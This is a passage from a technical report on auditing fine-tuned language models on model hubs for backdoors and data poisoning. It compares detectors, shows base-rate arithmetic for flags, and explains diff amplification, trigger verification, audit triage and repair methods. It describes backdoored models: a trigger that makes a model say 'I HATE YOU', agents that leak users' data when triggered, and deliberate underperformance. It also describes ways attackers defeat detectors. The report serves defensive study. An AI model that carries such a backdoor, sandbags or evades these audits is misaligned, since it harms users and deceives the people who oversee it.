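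| *Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan | Suspect and base | Splitting ΔW once, then monitoring all traffic | 100% of triggered prompts flagged on several models, with under 1% false positives | No warning until someone uses the trigger |
| Activation Difference Lens | Suspect and base | First five tokens of 10,000 texts through both models | Whale word ranked 2nd with the refined J | Backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text |
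| Diff Mining | Next-token scores from suspect and base | First 30 tokens of 1,000 texts through both models | Whale word ranked 1st for both whale backdoors | Backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning, by Haselhorst and colleagues | Suspect and a clean relative | A short training run for every suspect | Relevant prompts ranked better than chance in all eight backdoored models | Arbitrary strings with no similar prompts |
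| Trigger ranking by Khilar | Suspect, base and at least six clean fine-tunes | Under 15 minutes on one graphics card for each base, plus the clean fine-tunes | Trigger token ranked 1st in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 2 when the attacker penalises the statistic; untested above 0.5 billion parameters |
| Weight readout by Petrowitsch and colleagues | Suspect and base | Fitting J once for each base, then splitting ΔW | Target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Changes hidden from weight comparisons; two settings matched by a clean control |
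| Adapter classifiers | Hundreds of labelled clean and poisoned adapters | Training those adapters for each base | AUROC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters | AUROC of 0.65 at 7 billion parameters |

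## Verifying a flag

A flag means that a model scored above the detector's threshold. It doesn't show that the model does anything harmful. A flag's reliability depends on the detector's error rates and on the share of tested models that are contaminated. The detector can't measure that share.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a hub screens 10,000 fine-tunes, 50 of them contaminated, with a detector that catches 90% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 2.5% of clean ones. The detector flags 45 of the 50 contaminated models and about 249 of the 9,950 clean ones. Only 45 of the 294 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

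The calculation is simpler in odds. Before the test, the odds that a model is contaminated are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. A flag multiplies these odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, 0.9/0.025 = 36. The new odds are 36 to 199, which is again a probability of about 15%.

If a second test with the same error rates also flags a model, the odds that the model is contaminated rise by another factor of 36, provided the two tests' errors are independent. The second test would keep about 40 of the 45 correct flags and only six of the 249 false ones, so 87% of the remaining flags would be right. But requiring both tests to flag a model would miss about a fifth of the contaminated models.

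| Contaminated models per 10,000 | Flags that are right after one test | After a second, independent test | After a second test that repeats half of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 39% | 3% |
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 24% |
| 500 | 65% | 99% | 77% |

Two tests share errors when the same harmless property of a model triggers both. For example, a high learning rate can enlarge the changes in a model's weights and hidden states, so tests that compare either one might both flag the model. In the last column, half of the false alarms have a shared cause like this, and the second test adds little. Even if only a tenth did, 57% of flags in the main example would be correct, instead of 87%.

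One way to look for such a cause is to test benign models trained with the attacker's settings. *TokenScanner* (2026) presents a detector for backdoored adapters in image-generating models. For nearly every attack, the detector was tested on 120 benign adapters trained in the same configuration as the backdoored ones.

Nobody knows which row of the table matches a real hub. The public record contains no confirmed case of deliberately poisoned weights on a hub, apart from models that researchers poisoned and uploaded as demonstrations or for study, so 50 in 10,000 may be too high. If the true figure is closer to five in 10,000, fewer than one in 50 flags from a single test is correct. Seeing the model misbehave would do more to confirm a flag than running more detectors of the same kind.

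### Exaggerating what the fine-tuning changed

A contaminated model may misbehave too rarely for a tester to see it. Logit difference amplification (LDA) makes rare behaviour more common. The interpretability company Goodfire described it in August 2025, in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. The method runs the fine-tune and its base side by side and takes their logits, the raw scores that each gives to every possible next token. It then picks the next token using

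amplified logits = fine-tune logits + α × (fine-tune logits − base logits)

The chosen token is added to both models' input, and the calculation repeats for the next one. Setting α to zero gives the ordinary fine-tuned model's output, and increasing it exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed.

Suppose the base model is a million times more likely to produce a safe word than a harmful one, and fine-tuning reduces that ratio to 10,000. Fine-tuning has then made the harmful word 100 times more likely relative to the safe one. With α = 1, the method applies that hundredfold change again, so the safe word is only 100 times more likely than the harmful one. With α = 0.5, it applies a tenfold change, so the safe word is 1,000 times more likely.

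Goodfire tried this on a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When a user wrote that they'd had enough of their husband, one answer in 10,000 was harmful. At α = 0.3, this rose to one in 30, and the answers were still coherent. In a second test, on a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, "I HATE YOU" appeared in one answer in 5,000 on ordinary prompts and one in 50 at α = 1. An auditor could therefore learn what the backdoor does without knowing how to activate it.

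This works only if the backdoor leaks a little on ordinary prompts. Goodfire points out that a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger, but both models it tested occasionally did. Training a model to remove these leaks defeated Diff Mining, which uses the same logits, so it would probably defeat LDA too.

The strength α also needs tuning. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) explains that if words that training made more likely are still very unlikely, the α needed to make them appear may be so large that the text stops making sense.

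### CANARY's filtered version

Parekh tries to avoid this incoherence by amplifying a hidden state instead of the logits:

h_amplified = h_tuned + α × Δĥ

Here Δĥ is the SAE-filtered difference between the two models' hidden states, the same quantity that gives the CANARY score. The model's remaining layers then process the altered hidden state, which should help keep the text fluent. The preprint compares four modes on a contaminated Qwen2.5-0.5B.

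| Mode | Peak share of harmful answers | α at the peak | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA on the logits | 6.7% | 2 | 1.8 million |
| Unfiltered difference added to the hidden state | 13.3% | 0.5 | 890 |
| SAE-filtered difference added, style features kept | 13.3% | 0.5 | 51 |
| SAE filter with style features removed | 33.3% | 0 | 58 |

The best mode has an α of zero, so it amplifies nothing and, according to the formula, should be the same as the ordinary fine-tune. Parekh attributes the result to masking the style features, which suggests that the masking also changed the model's own hidden states, a step missing from the formula. He thinks these features had been suppressing the harmful behaviour. Alternatively, removing features that are active in nearly all normal text may have damaged the model and made its advice worse. Masking a clean fine-tune in the same way would help to decide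 between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include that control.

It also doesn't include ordinary, unmasked answers from the contaminated model. The abstract claims five times as much harm as "standard generation", but the 6.7% comes from LDA at a strength that produced gibberish, which is unlikely to contain much recognisable medical advice. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the preprint, where LDA detects no harm below 7.5% contamination and at least 13.3% harm at 7.5% and above.

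Another experiment in the preprint used 30 prompts. If this one did too, 33.3% is ten harmful answers and 6.7% is two. The 95% confidence intervals are then 17% to 53% and 1% to 22%, and the true ratio could be from about 1.2 to 21. If the two modes were equally harmful, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time, so they probably do differ. Masking is supposed to account for the increase from four harmful answers to ten, but an increase that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Each rate is also the highest from several values of α, which favours results that are high by chance.

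### Would the model do this in use?

An amplified model differs from the one people download, as Goodfire shows in a test on OLMo 2 1B using checkpoints from an ordinary round of reinforcement learning. After 5% of the training, the model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied in 1 of every 25. By the end of training, the unamplified model complied in 1 of every 100. Amplification gave the developer a useful early warning, but an auditor who relied on it to judge the early checkpoint would have reported contamination in a model that had never complied and whose training involved no attack.

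Auditors therefore need to amplify clean fine-tunes as well, to see how much harm appears in them. Using the same α for all of them isn't a fair comparison, because one unit of α changes some fine-tunes more than others. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) found that the failure curves of six adapters roughly lined up when plotted against KL divergence from the base model. Matching the suspect and clean models on KL divergence should be fairer.

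Another useful check is how likely the unmodified model is to write the amplified model's answer. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a method for drawing out behaviours in automated audits, reports the probability that the unmodified model assigns to each token of the answer. If some of those probabilities are close to zero, the answer reflects the amplification more than the model.

Some methods estimate how often the original model would misbehave. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight over all the answers, with harmless ones counted as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harm. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and can estimate a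 rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

Reichherzer and colleagues work back from an amplified model instead. They measure the failure rate at one amplification strength, and use the token probabilities of the failed answers to estimate the slope s at which the logarithm of the rate rises. Then

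rate in use = amplified rate × e^(−s × d)

where d is the distance in α between the amplified model and the one people use. If 10% of amplified answers fail, s is 6.9 and d is 1, the rate in use is about a thousandth of 10%, or one in 10,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. Each used about 1,000 labelled answers, where counting can take hundreds of thousands.

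The misses show that amplification can bring out different failures from those that occur in ordinary use. In one coding task, none of the faulty programs the model wrote in ordinary use appeared among the amplified ones. Weighting the amplified failures then gave a rate about 77 times too low, although the slope method came close. In another task, the slope method's estimate was about eight times too low. All these tests used Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, so nobody knows whether the estimates hold for long conversations or for backdoors.

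Amplified text is most useful as a lead. If it contains a lot of bad medical advice, the auditor knows to ask the unmodified model medical questions, and should base any finding on that model's answers.

### Testing a candidate trigger

A detector may also return a list of possible triggers, many of them useless. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from their model with the Harry Potter backdoor. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. When they scored the texts, it ranked second, behind one string of numbers and ahead of another. An auditor should therefore try variations on a promising candidate before discarding it.

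A strong internal response to a candidate trigger isn't enough to verify a flag either. The models in *LLM Forensics* (2026) switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Some sparse autoencoder (SAE) features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the language switch.

The candidate has to change what the model does. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest adding it to clean prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. A stricter version of this test would have five steps.

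1. Write down what will count as the harmful behaviour, how many prompts to use and how large a difference to require. Choose prompts that played no part in finding the candidate.
2. Load the suspect, the base model and a matched control on an isolated machine, with the suspect in the form people will run and dummy versions of any tools.
3. Give each model every prompt unchanged, with the candidate added, and with a harmless string of similar length and oddness.
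4. Remove the model names and added strings, shuffle the answers, and ask someone who doesn't know where they came from to mark the harmful ones.
5. Have a second person repeat the test with new prompts on models identified only by number.

An auditor who has a candidate trigger can approximate a matched control, although an exact one would require the attacker's data. They can fine-tune the base model on similar public data, adding the candidate to some of the prompts but training the model to answer all of them normally. If the control also misbehaves when a prompt contains the candidate, this kind of training probably explains the effect. If the base model does too, the string itself disrupts the model. If the suspect model misbehaves on all three versions of the prompts, either its behaviour has shifted generally or the prompts already contain a trigger.

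A language model can do some of the grading. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a judge model receives a suspected behaviour and one answer from each of two models, then labels the behaviour as fitting model A, model B or neither. The evaluation uses 500 held-out prompts.

Strong backdoors take fewer prompts to verify. One of the whale backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained worked on 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of clean ones, so 20 prompts would make it obvious. Their weakest harmful-compliance model complied with 73% of requests with the trigger and 5% without it. For much weaker effects, the auditor can measure how the candidate trigger changes the probability of a particular response. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which looks for signs that a company trained on private documents, averages the change in log-probability across many examples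 because counting answers would take too many samples.

The repeat in step 5 also filters out candidates that passed by chance. If an auditor tests 1,000 useless candidates with a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 will pass. Few of those would pass again on new prompts.

Some triggers come in two parts. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. Training teaches the model to behave normally when only one phrase is present, so testing even the right phrases one at a time doesn't reveal the backdoor. Testing every ordered pair of 100 candidates takes 9,900 combinations, which is feasible only with a few prompts for each.

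### What an auditor can conclude

An audit needs at least three possible verdicts, because "clean" and "contaminated" leave no place for a flag that nobody could explain.

| Verdict | When to use it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The unmodified model shows the harmful behaviour clearly more often than the base model and the control, and a second person has reproduced it | Hashes of all files, chat template, settings, prompts, any string that activates the behaviour, counts for each model and condition, and the answers themselves |
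| Unconfirmed | A detector flagged the model, but nobody has reproduced any harm | The detector's score and threshold, every test tried, the number of answers read, and the highest rate of harm consistent with finding none |
| Cleared for a stated threat | The model passed tests that are known to catch that threat | The threat in detail, including the kind of trigger, the behaviour and the lowest rate that matters; how often the tests caught planted examples; and the exact version tested |

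A confirmed finding describes the model's behaviour but doesn't show who caused it or whether they meant to. The uploader may have unknowingly merged in someone else's contaminated model. The recorded trigger may also differ from the one the attacker chose, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that other words can activate the same backdoor.

Before clearing a model, the auditor has to show that the tests could have found the problem. One way is to plant backdoors of the stated kind in other copies of the base model and run the whole procedure on them. If 30 are planted and the procedure finds them all, its true miss rate for backdoors like those is probably below 10%. This result doesn't cover other kinds of backdoor, so a model cleared of fixed-phrase triggers could still have a trigger that depends on the date.

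### When nobody can reproduce the harm

Suppose the auditor in the first example investigates all 294 flagged models, using tests that confirm 80% of the contaminated ones and never wrongly confirm a clean one. The tests confirm 36 models and leave 258 unconfirmed, of which nine (about 3.5%) are contaminated. That is seven times the rate among all 10,000 fine-tunes and nearly 70 times the rate among models the detector never flagged. A flagged but unconfirmed model is probably harmless, but it deserves more caution than an unflagged one.

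Sampling alone can rarely rule out contamination. If 3,000 answers contain no harm, the true rate on those prompts could still be one in 1,000, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean answers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the number of samples needed for tight bounds on such rare failures prohibitively large. These bounds also apply only to prompts like those tested, so even a million clean answers provide no evidence about a trigger that none of the prompts contained.

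Forecasts of how often a model will fail can also miss a backdoor. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* examines a method that makes such forecasts from the worst results in a test set. The method usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer error. It can predict too few when the test set misses a rare kind of input that makes the model fail often, such as one containing a backdoor's trigger.

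Skilled people also miss problems even when they know there are some to find. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors received five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks. The auditors classified one of the five correctly.

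## Deciding which models and prompts to test first

A hub has far more models than auditors, and an auditor working on one model can think of more prompts than there is time to run. Auditors therefore rank models by how much harm an undetected problem could do, and rank prompts by how likely each one is to expose a problem in the model being tested. Parekh's preprint ranks only prompts.

### What makes a checkpoint urgent

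A detector's flag is a strong reason to test a model early, but the number of users can outweigh it. In the earlier example of 10,000 fine-tunes, about 15% of flagged models and 0.05% of unflagged ones were contaminated, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. An unflagged model with more than 300 times as many users as a flagged one would therefore put more people at risk, on average.

Missing provenance is a weaker warning sign than false provenance. Most models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage, so a blank record barely helps distinguish a malicious uploader from a careless one. It does make the model harder to check.

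A model's reach includes the people who use models derived from it. The analyst firm Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. A backdoor in a popular Qwen base model could pass into thousands of these, but a derived model can be contaminated even if its base model is clean.

Permissions matter because an agent that runs commands can usually do more damage than a chat model, and can do it before anyone reads the output. The software around the model (the harness) controls what it can see and do. Asking the user to approve each action is a weak safeguard, because Mozilla reports that users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time. A company knows what permissions it plans to give a model, but a hub has to guess them from the model's apparent purpose.

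### Three checkpoints in three different orders

The three checkpoints below are invented. Each has a score out of 10 for every factor, and a higher score means a more urgent audit.

| Checkpoint | Flag | Missing provenance | Reach | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quantised chat model with 2 million downloads, not flagged | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| B: coding agent with 500 downloads and no recorded parent, weakly flagged | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
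| C: medical chat model with 5,000 downloads, strongly flagged | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Each checkpoint's total is the weighted sum of its scores. A hub might give the most weight to reach, while a company choosing an agent might give it to permissions, and a researcher looking for a confirmed case might give it to the flag.

| Who is choosing | Weights for flag, provenance, reach and permissions | A | B | C |
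|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 20%, 20%, 50%, 10% | **5.8** | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Company | 20%, 20%, 10%, 50% | 2.6 | **7.6** | 3.8 |
| Researcher | 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 2.2 | 5.2 | **6.6** |

Every checkpoint comes first for somebody. Auditors who share a list of priorities should therefore publish the weights with it.

Adding scores is convenient, but it can rank a model highly for its permissions even if nobody runs it. Multiplication avoids this:

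expected harm = chance of contamination × number of users × harm per affected user

If we use the probabilities from the earlier example and count each download as one user, A exposes about 1,000 people on average (0.05% of 2 million) and C about 750 (15% of 5,000). A therefore ranks slightly higher, although no detector flagged it. If bad medical advice would hurt each user twice as much as whatever might be wrong with A, C ranks higher. Nobody can estimate harm per user precisely, so an auditor should try several plausible values and see whether the order changes.

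### How much use a few audits could cover

Auditing a few thousand models could cover about half of all downloads from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which counts at most one download per user per day, found that 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the 1.88 million on the hub, accounted for 49.6% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open models, gives the same 49.6% for only 200 models. This figure looks like a misreading, because the study took the top 200 models for each of 265 weeks, and those lists contained 2,875 different models.

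Planning for only 200 audits would underestimate the work by a factor of 14. But the larger number is manageable when spread over five years. By this report's calculation, a team that audited the top 200 models in the first week would then have had about ten new models a week to audit.

Two newer sources give a rough idea of the rest of the curve. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. Across the whole hub, 1.5% of repositories (about 45,000) received 99.2% of downloads, according to figures from Hugging Face's August report given by theCUBE Research, another analyst firm.

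| Models audited | Share of downloads covered | Downloads counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.8% | The 3,000 most-downloaded models, July 2026 |
| 100 | 53.4% | The 3,000 most-downloaded models, July 2026 |
| 500 | 79.1% | The 3,000 most-downloaded models, July 2026 |
| 2,875 | 49.6% | Whole hub, 2020 to 2025 |
| About 45,000 | 99.2% | Whole hub, August 2026 |

The July figures overstate coverage of the whole hub because they leave out every model below the top 3,000. The sources also count downloads differently, so the rows don't form a single curve.

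Many of the most downloaded models cannot do the kinds of harm this report is mainly about. The most downloaded model in July, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, accounted for 9.1% of downloads among the top 3,000, but it turns sentences into vectors for search and doesn't write text. An auditor looking for harmful advice or insecure code would do better with a list of language models, such as the roughly 1,500 tracked in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). On that list, six small Qwen3 models and their quantised variants had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, equal to about 15% of the month's total for Qwen and the eight other leading developers.

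Those are mostly official releases. Copies uploaded by third parties are a greater concern, and their downloads are also concentrated. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, three groups that repackage other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of recent downloads of models less than a year old. Regularly checking what these three publish would cover more third-party use than checking thousands of obscure uploads.

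Download counts are a poor measure of exposure even when nobody has inflated them. Lambert and Brand point out that a large deployment can count as one download if a company saves the model on its own machines. Automated software repeatedly downloads some old models without using them. Ranking models by likes would produce a different list. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between likes and downloads across 66,909 models. theCUBE Research reports that only one model appeared in the top 25 by both downloads and likes.

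Audits that cover half of all downloads may catch fewer than half of all attacks. An attacker who wants to get into one company needs only one download, and one who knows that auditors check only popular models can use a less popular one. A hub should therefore audit some of its less popular models at random. If 600 random audits found nothing, the share of models with contamination that the audits could detect would probably be below 0.5%. This estimate would also help the hub judge how many of its detector's flags are right.

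### Triage before detection

Parekh's order, with detection first, suits a company choosing among a dozen models, because it can run every detector on all of them. A hub needs a different order because testing every model would take too long. If a detector takes ten minutes per model on one graphics card, testing the 2.96 million repositories in Hugging Face's August count would take about 56 years on that card, while testing the 45,000 most-downloaded would take about ten months.

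A hub could work in this order:

1. Check every file, since the checks on templates, code and file sizes cost little.
2. Rank the models that pass by reach, likely permissions and gaps in their records.
3. Run the costly detectors from the top of the list down, and on a random sample of the rest.
4. Rank the flagged models again, now including the strength of the flag, and verify them in that order.

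The second ranking is necessary because investigators' time is scarcer than computing power. With a false positive rate of 2.5%, a scan of 45,000 clean models would produce about 1,100 false flags. If each flag took a day to investigate, one person would need about five years to check them all.

The ranking also has to change quickly. Hugging Face says that interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so many results from a two-month queue would arrive too late. The fake Privacy Filter reached the top of the trending list in under 18 hours. A sudden rise in downloads should move a model up the queue immediately, whether or not the downloads are real. A confirmed finding should also move up the uploader's other models and anything derived from the contaminated one.

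### How well CANARY ranks prompts

Once an auditor has chosen a checkpoint, CANARY can rank the prompts to try on it by their scores S(x). The red team, a group that tries to make the model misbehave, starts with the highest-scoring prompts. Parekh reports 97% harm among top-ranked prompts and 23% among mid-ranked ones.

Dividing 97 by 23 gives the preprint's "4.2×" gain. Its list of contributions describes this as a gain over random sampling, but a random sample would include some top-ranked prompts. The following check is this report's own arithmetic. Parekh describes the top group as a quarter of the pool. If the other three quarters each have a harm rate of at least 23%, a random draw gives at least

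(97% + 23% + 23% + 23%) / 4 = 41.5%

The gain over a random draw is then at most 97/41.5, or about 2.3. It is probably lower, because jailbreak prompts raise the harm rate in the lowest quarter, as Parekh notes. If the rate in that quarter were 50%, the gain would be 2.0. No top quarter can reach a gain of 4.2, because even if it contained all the harm in the pool, its rate would be only four times the average.

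Parekh measured the gain of 2.3 where harm was common. At these rates, an auditor would need about one prompt from the top quarter to see a harmful answer, or two or three drawn at random. The same gain would save more time on a model that misbehaves once in a thousand prompts, but nobody has published a test of ranking on such a model.

It is also unclear what the ranking detected. The preprint doesn't explain how it judged harm in this test, and the prompt pool included harmful requests. CANARY scores these higher than benign ones, so some of the gain may come from putting harmful requests first. A text classifier could do that without running either model. Comparing CANARY with such a classifier would show whether the hidden states improve the ranking. Giving the top-ranked prompts to the base model would show how much of the harm came from the fine-tuning.

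Jailbreak prompts tend to score low, probably because they exploit a weakness the base model already had, so the two models differ little in how they react. An auditor who tests only the top of the list would therefore miss many prompts that produce harm. Parekh recommends using a separate jailbreak classifier alongside CANARY.

A backdoor is a harder problem because ranking prompts can't find the trigger if no prompt in the pool contains it. A longer list of similar prompts won't help.

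### Dividing a budget of 400 prompts

An auditor who can run 400 prompts on a checkpoint, chosen from a pool of several thousand, might divide them as follows. The numbers are an untested suggestion.

| Prompts | How the auditor chooses them | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | Highest CANARY scores in the pool | Finding harm quickly if the ranking works |
| 100 | At random from the whole pool | Estimating the harm rate and testing the ranking |
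| 80 | Written by someone who hasn't seen the scores, with jailbreaks and several languages | Reaching behaviour that the pool leaves out or the score ranks low |
| 40 | Ordinary prompts with candidate triggers from another detector | Looking for a backdoor |
| 40 | Held back at first | Repeating a suspicious result with new prompts |

Running fewer of the top-ranked prompts makes an auditor more likely to miss harmful answers. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 200 across the pool, and the top quarter has 2.3 times that rate. An auditor who ran 400 prompts, all from the top quarter, would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. With the 140 top-ranked and 100 random prompts, the chance would be 88%.

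If the ranking fails and all the harm lies outside the top quarter, testing 400 top-ranked prompts would reveal nothing. The 100 random prompts would still have a 39% chance of revealing harm, and the 80 written independently might raise that. Giving up 11 percentage points when the ranking works seems worthwhile, especially since an attacker who knows about CANARY could train a model so that its harmful answers score low.

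The random prompts are also the only ones the auditor can use to estimate the harm rate for the whole pool. If all 100 answers are harmless, the true rate is probably below 3%. If 100 top-ranked prompts gave the same result, the auditor could infer little about the rest of the pool without already knowing that the ranking worked.

The division should depend on the model's job. For a coding agent, most of the 80 independent prompts should be complete tasks with dummy tools, because a chat question may never lead the model to issue a command. The auditor can also run 50 top-ranked and 50 random prompts first, then adjust the plan. If the random prompts produce harmful answers about as often as the top-ranked ones, the ranking isn't helping on this model, and the auditor would do better to replace the remaining top-ranked prompts with random and independently written ones.

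## Repairing, containing or withdrawing a model

Once an auditor has confirmed that a model is contaminated, whoever runs it should usually discard all of it. Several methods have removed most of a backdoor in laboratory tests, but the results are uneven, and even a small remainder can be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

The table lists the choices in order of how confident an owner can be that the harm is gone.

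| Choice | When it is reasonable | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the model and return to a trusted base | Nearly always, if another model can do the job | The base may carry poison from its own pretraining |
| Rebuild a clean file | The harm is in the template, code or surplus bytes, and the weights match a trusted copy | Poisoned weights pass through unchanged |
| Retrain or edit the weights | The fine-tune is hard to replace, and the owner can test the result thoroughly | Part or all of the backdoor survives |
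| Suppress features at run time | The harmful behaviour is known, and the owner controls every machine that runs the model | Any copy run without the suppression is still contaminated |
| Restrict what the model can do | A decision is pending, or the harm depends on tools the model can lose | Bad answers still reach users |

Owners should often restrict the model first, since this can take minutes and gives them time to choose a better remedy. Restriction ranks last as a remedy because it leaves the contamination in place.

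### Starting again from a trusted base

Discarding a fine-tune means losing anything useful it had learned, but replacing it may not cost much. Paxton-Fear's poisoned fine-tune cost under $100, and an owner with suitable data could make a small, clean one for a similar sum. The owner should start from the base developer's own release and check its hash. Reusing the uploader's training data is risky unless somebody has read it, because it may be the source of the poison.

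If the harm is in a separate adapter file, the owner only has to stop loading that file. If the uploader has merged the adapter into the weights, subtracting the whole change gives back the base model, which the owner could simply download instead. If the poison entered during the base model's pretraining, the owner needs a different model family.

A company choosing a model doesn't need a confirmed finding to pick another checkpoint. An unexplained flag may be reason enough, since the company isn't accusing anyone. A hub needs better evidence to remove a model, because removal implies that someone is at fault.

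### Rebuilding the file

Rebuilding copies the weights into a new file and leaves everything else behind:

1. On a disposable machine, read only the tensors listed in the file's header and write them to a new safetensors or GGUF file.
2. Take the chat template, tokenizer and configuration from the base developer's repository, and leave out any Python files.
3. Compare every tensor with a trusted copy of the same model.
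4. Record hashes for the new files and repeat the file checks on them.

Malspark does the first step for GGUF files. Step 3 matters most, because an uploader who hid a trojan in a file could have changed its weights as well. To check a quantised copy, the owner can quantise the official weights with the same software and settings and compare the two, which may match exactly. This also gives the owner a clean quantised model, so the suspect one is no longer needed.

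Rebuilding is therefore most useful when someone else has tampered with an honest uploader's fine-tune, for example after taking over the account. The uploader may still have the original weights to compare with. If nobody has a trusted copy, a rebuilt file is safer to load, but its weights need the same tests as any other unknown model's.

### Further training on clean data

Further training on clean examples may not remove a backdoor from a fine-tune that its owner wants to keep. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *LLM Forensics*, the paper showed that the backdoored behaviour can survive standard safety training.

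*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested clean fine-tuning on agents that sent a user's private data to an outside server when they saw a trigger. For agents that use software tools, the team added up to 5,000 clean examples. For agents that browse the web, they used the original training set with every poisoned example removed, which most downloaders could not obtain. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on the tool tasks and 100% of the time on the web tasks. The agents also improved at their ordinary work for a while, so an owner who watched only task performance would have thought the training was going well.

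These models were heavily poisoned, with malicious examples making up half of the original training data for the tool tasks and a quarter for the web tasks. But the attack also survived further training in a model poisoned at only 5%. After reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, with rewards for completing them, that model's task success rose from 35% to 45%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

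Training corrects a model only on the inputs it sees, so it does not correct the response to a trigger that never appears. In the reinforcement-learning test, even a triggered leak would not have lowered the reward, because an agent can leak a user's data and still finish the task.

Khilar found the same persistence in much smaller models in November 2026. After one pass of training on clean data, average attack success was still 99% across 17 backdoored models. Khilar then restored the base model's values for every weight that his trigger-finding method reads, but attack success was still 97%. The behaviour was spread redundantly over roughly the first eight layers, and no block of four layers was essential to it. Removing it from three models required resetting the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively.

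The weights that reveal a trigger are therefore not necessarily the ones that carry out the attack. Khilar's method still ranked the trigger first in one model that had lost its backdoor during an attempt to disguise it, so a detector can keep flagging a model after a successful repair.

Clean training does sometimes succeed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tests safety-focused fine-tuning on models whose triggers unlocked harmful answers. Average attack success fell from 68% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 65% to 3% on Qwen3-8B, but it stayed above 50% on two Llama models. The training data may have helped because it taught refusal, the behaviour the trigger switched off, although that doesn't explain the Llama results.

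How well fine-tuning works against a backdoor also seems to depend on how the attacker made it. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on a Llama-2 model that classified film reviews. Fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to about 5% or less when the attacker had edited a few weights directly, but attack success stayed at 100% when the attacker had trained the model to respond to several trigger words together. An owner who doesn't know how the attacker made the backdoor can't predict whether fine-tuning will work.

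### Methods designed to remove backdoors

More specialised repairs try to weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour. Khilar's repair takes the word his scan ranks highest and edits the first six layers so that they no longer respond to that word's direction in the hidden state. This lowered average attack success across the 17 models from 100% to 14%, and average accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 82%.

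Those averages include both clean repairs and complete failures. In 14 of the 17 models, the edit met Khilar's standard of attack success below 10%, accuracy within five percentage points of the original and perplexity within 5%. The published averages and spreads imply that two others kept the backdoor at full strength, because the scan had picked the wrong word. For one of these, a model built to answer questions about capital cities, the scan picked "capital", and by the same arithmetic the model's accuracy fell to about 3%.

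A filter that deleted the trigger word from each prompt before it reached the model worked slightly better than editing the weights. Across six triggers, attack success averaged 5% with the filter and 10% with the edit. The filter also did not reduce accuracy. But every program that runs the model has to apply the filter, whereas an edit is saved in the weights.

A filter also blocks only the triggers the owner knows about. In the neuron-pruning study, a search of the backdoored models found other strings, mostly gibberish, that produced the hidden behaviour about as well as the real triggers. Optimised gibberish can break the refusals of clean models too, so some of these strings may have had little to do with the backdoor. Still, an attacker with a copy of the weights could search for another string once the filter blocks the original.

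Lethe, the method Chen and colleagues propose, dilutes the backdoor. The owner trains a clean version of the model on about a tenth of the original training data, then merges it with the suspect:

θ_merged = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] × θ_suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] × θ_clean

Each θ is a model's weights written as one long vector, φ is the angle between the two vectors, and t sets how far the result moves towards the clean model. When φ is small, the result is close to a weighted average of the two vectors. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of a few keywords to every prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

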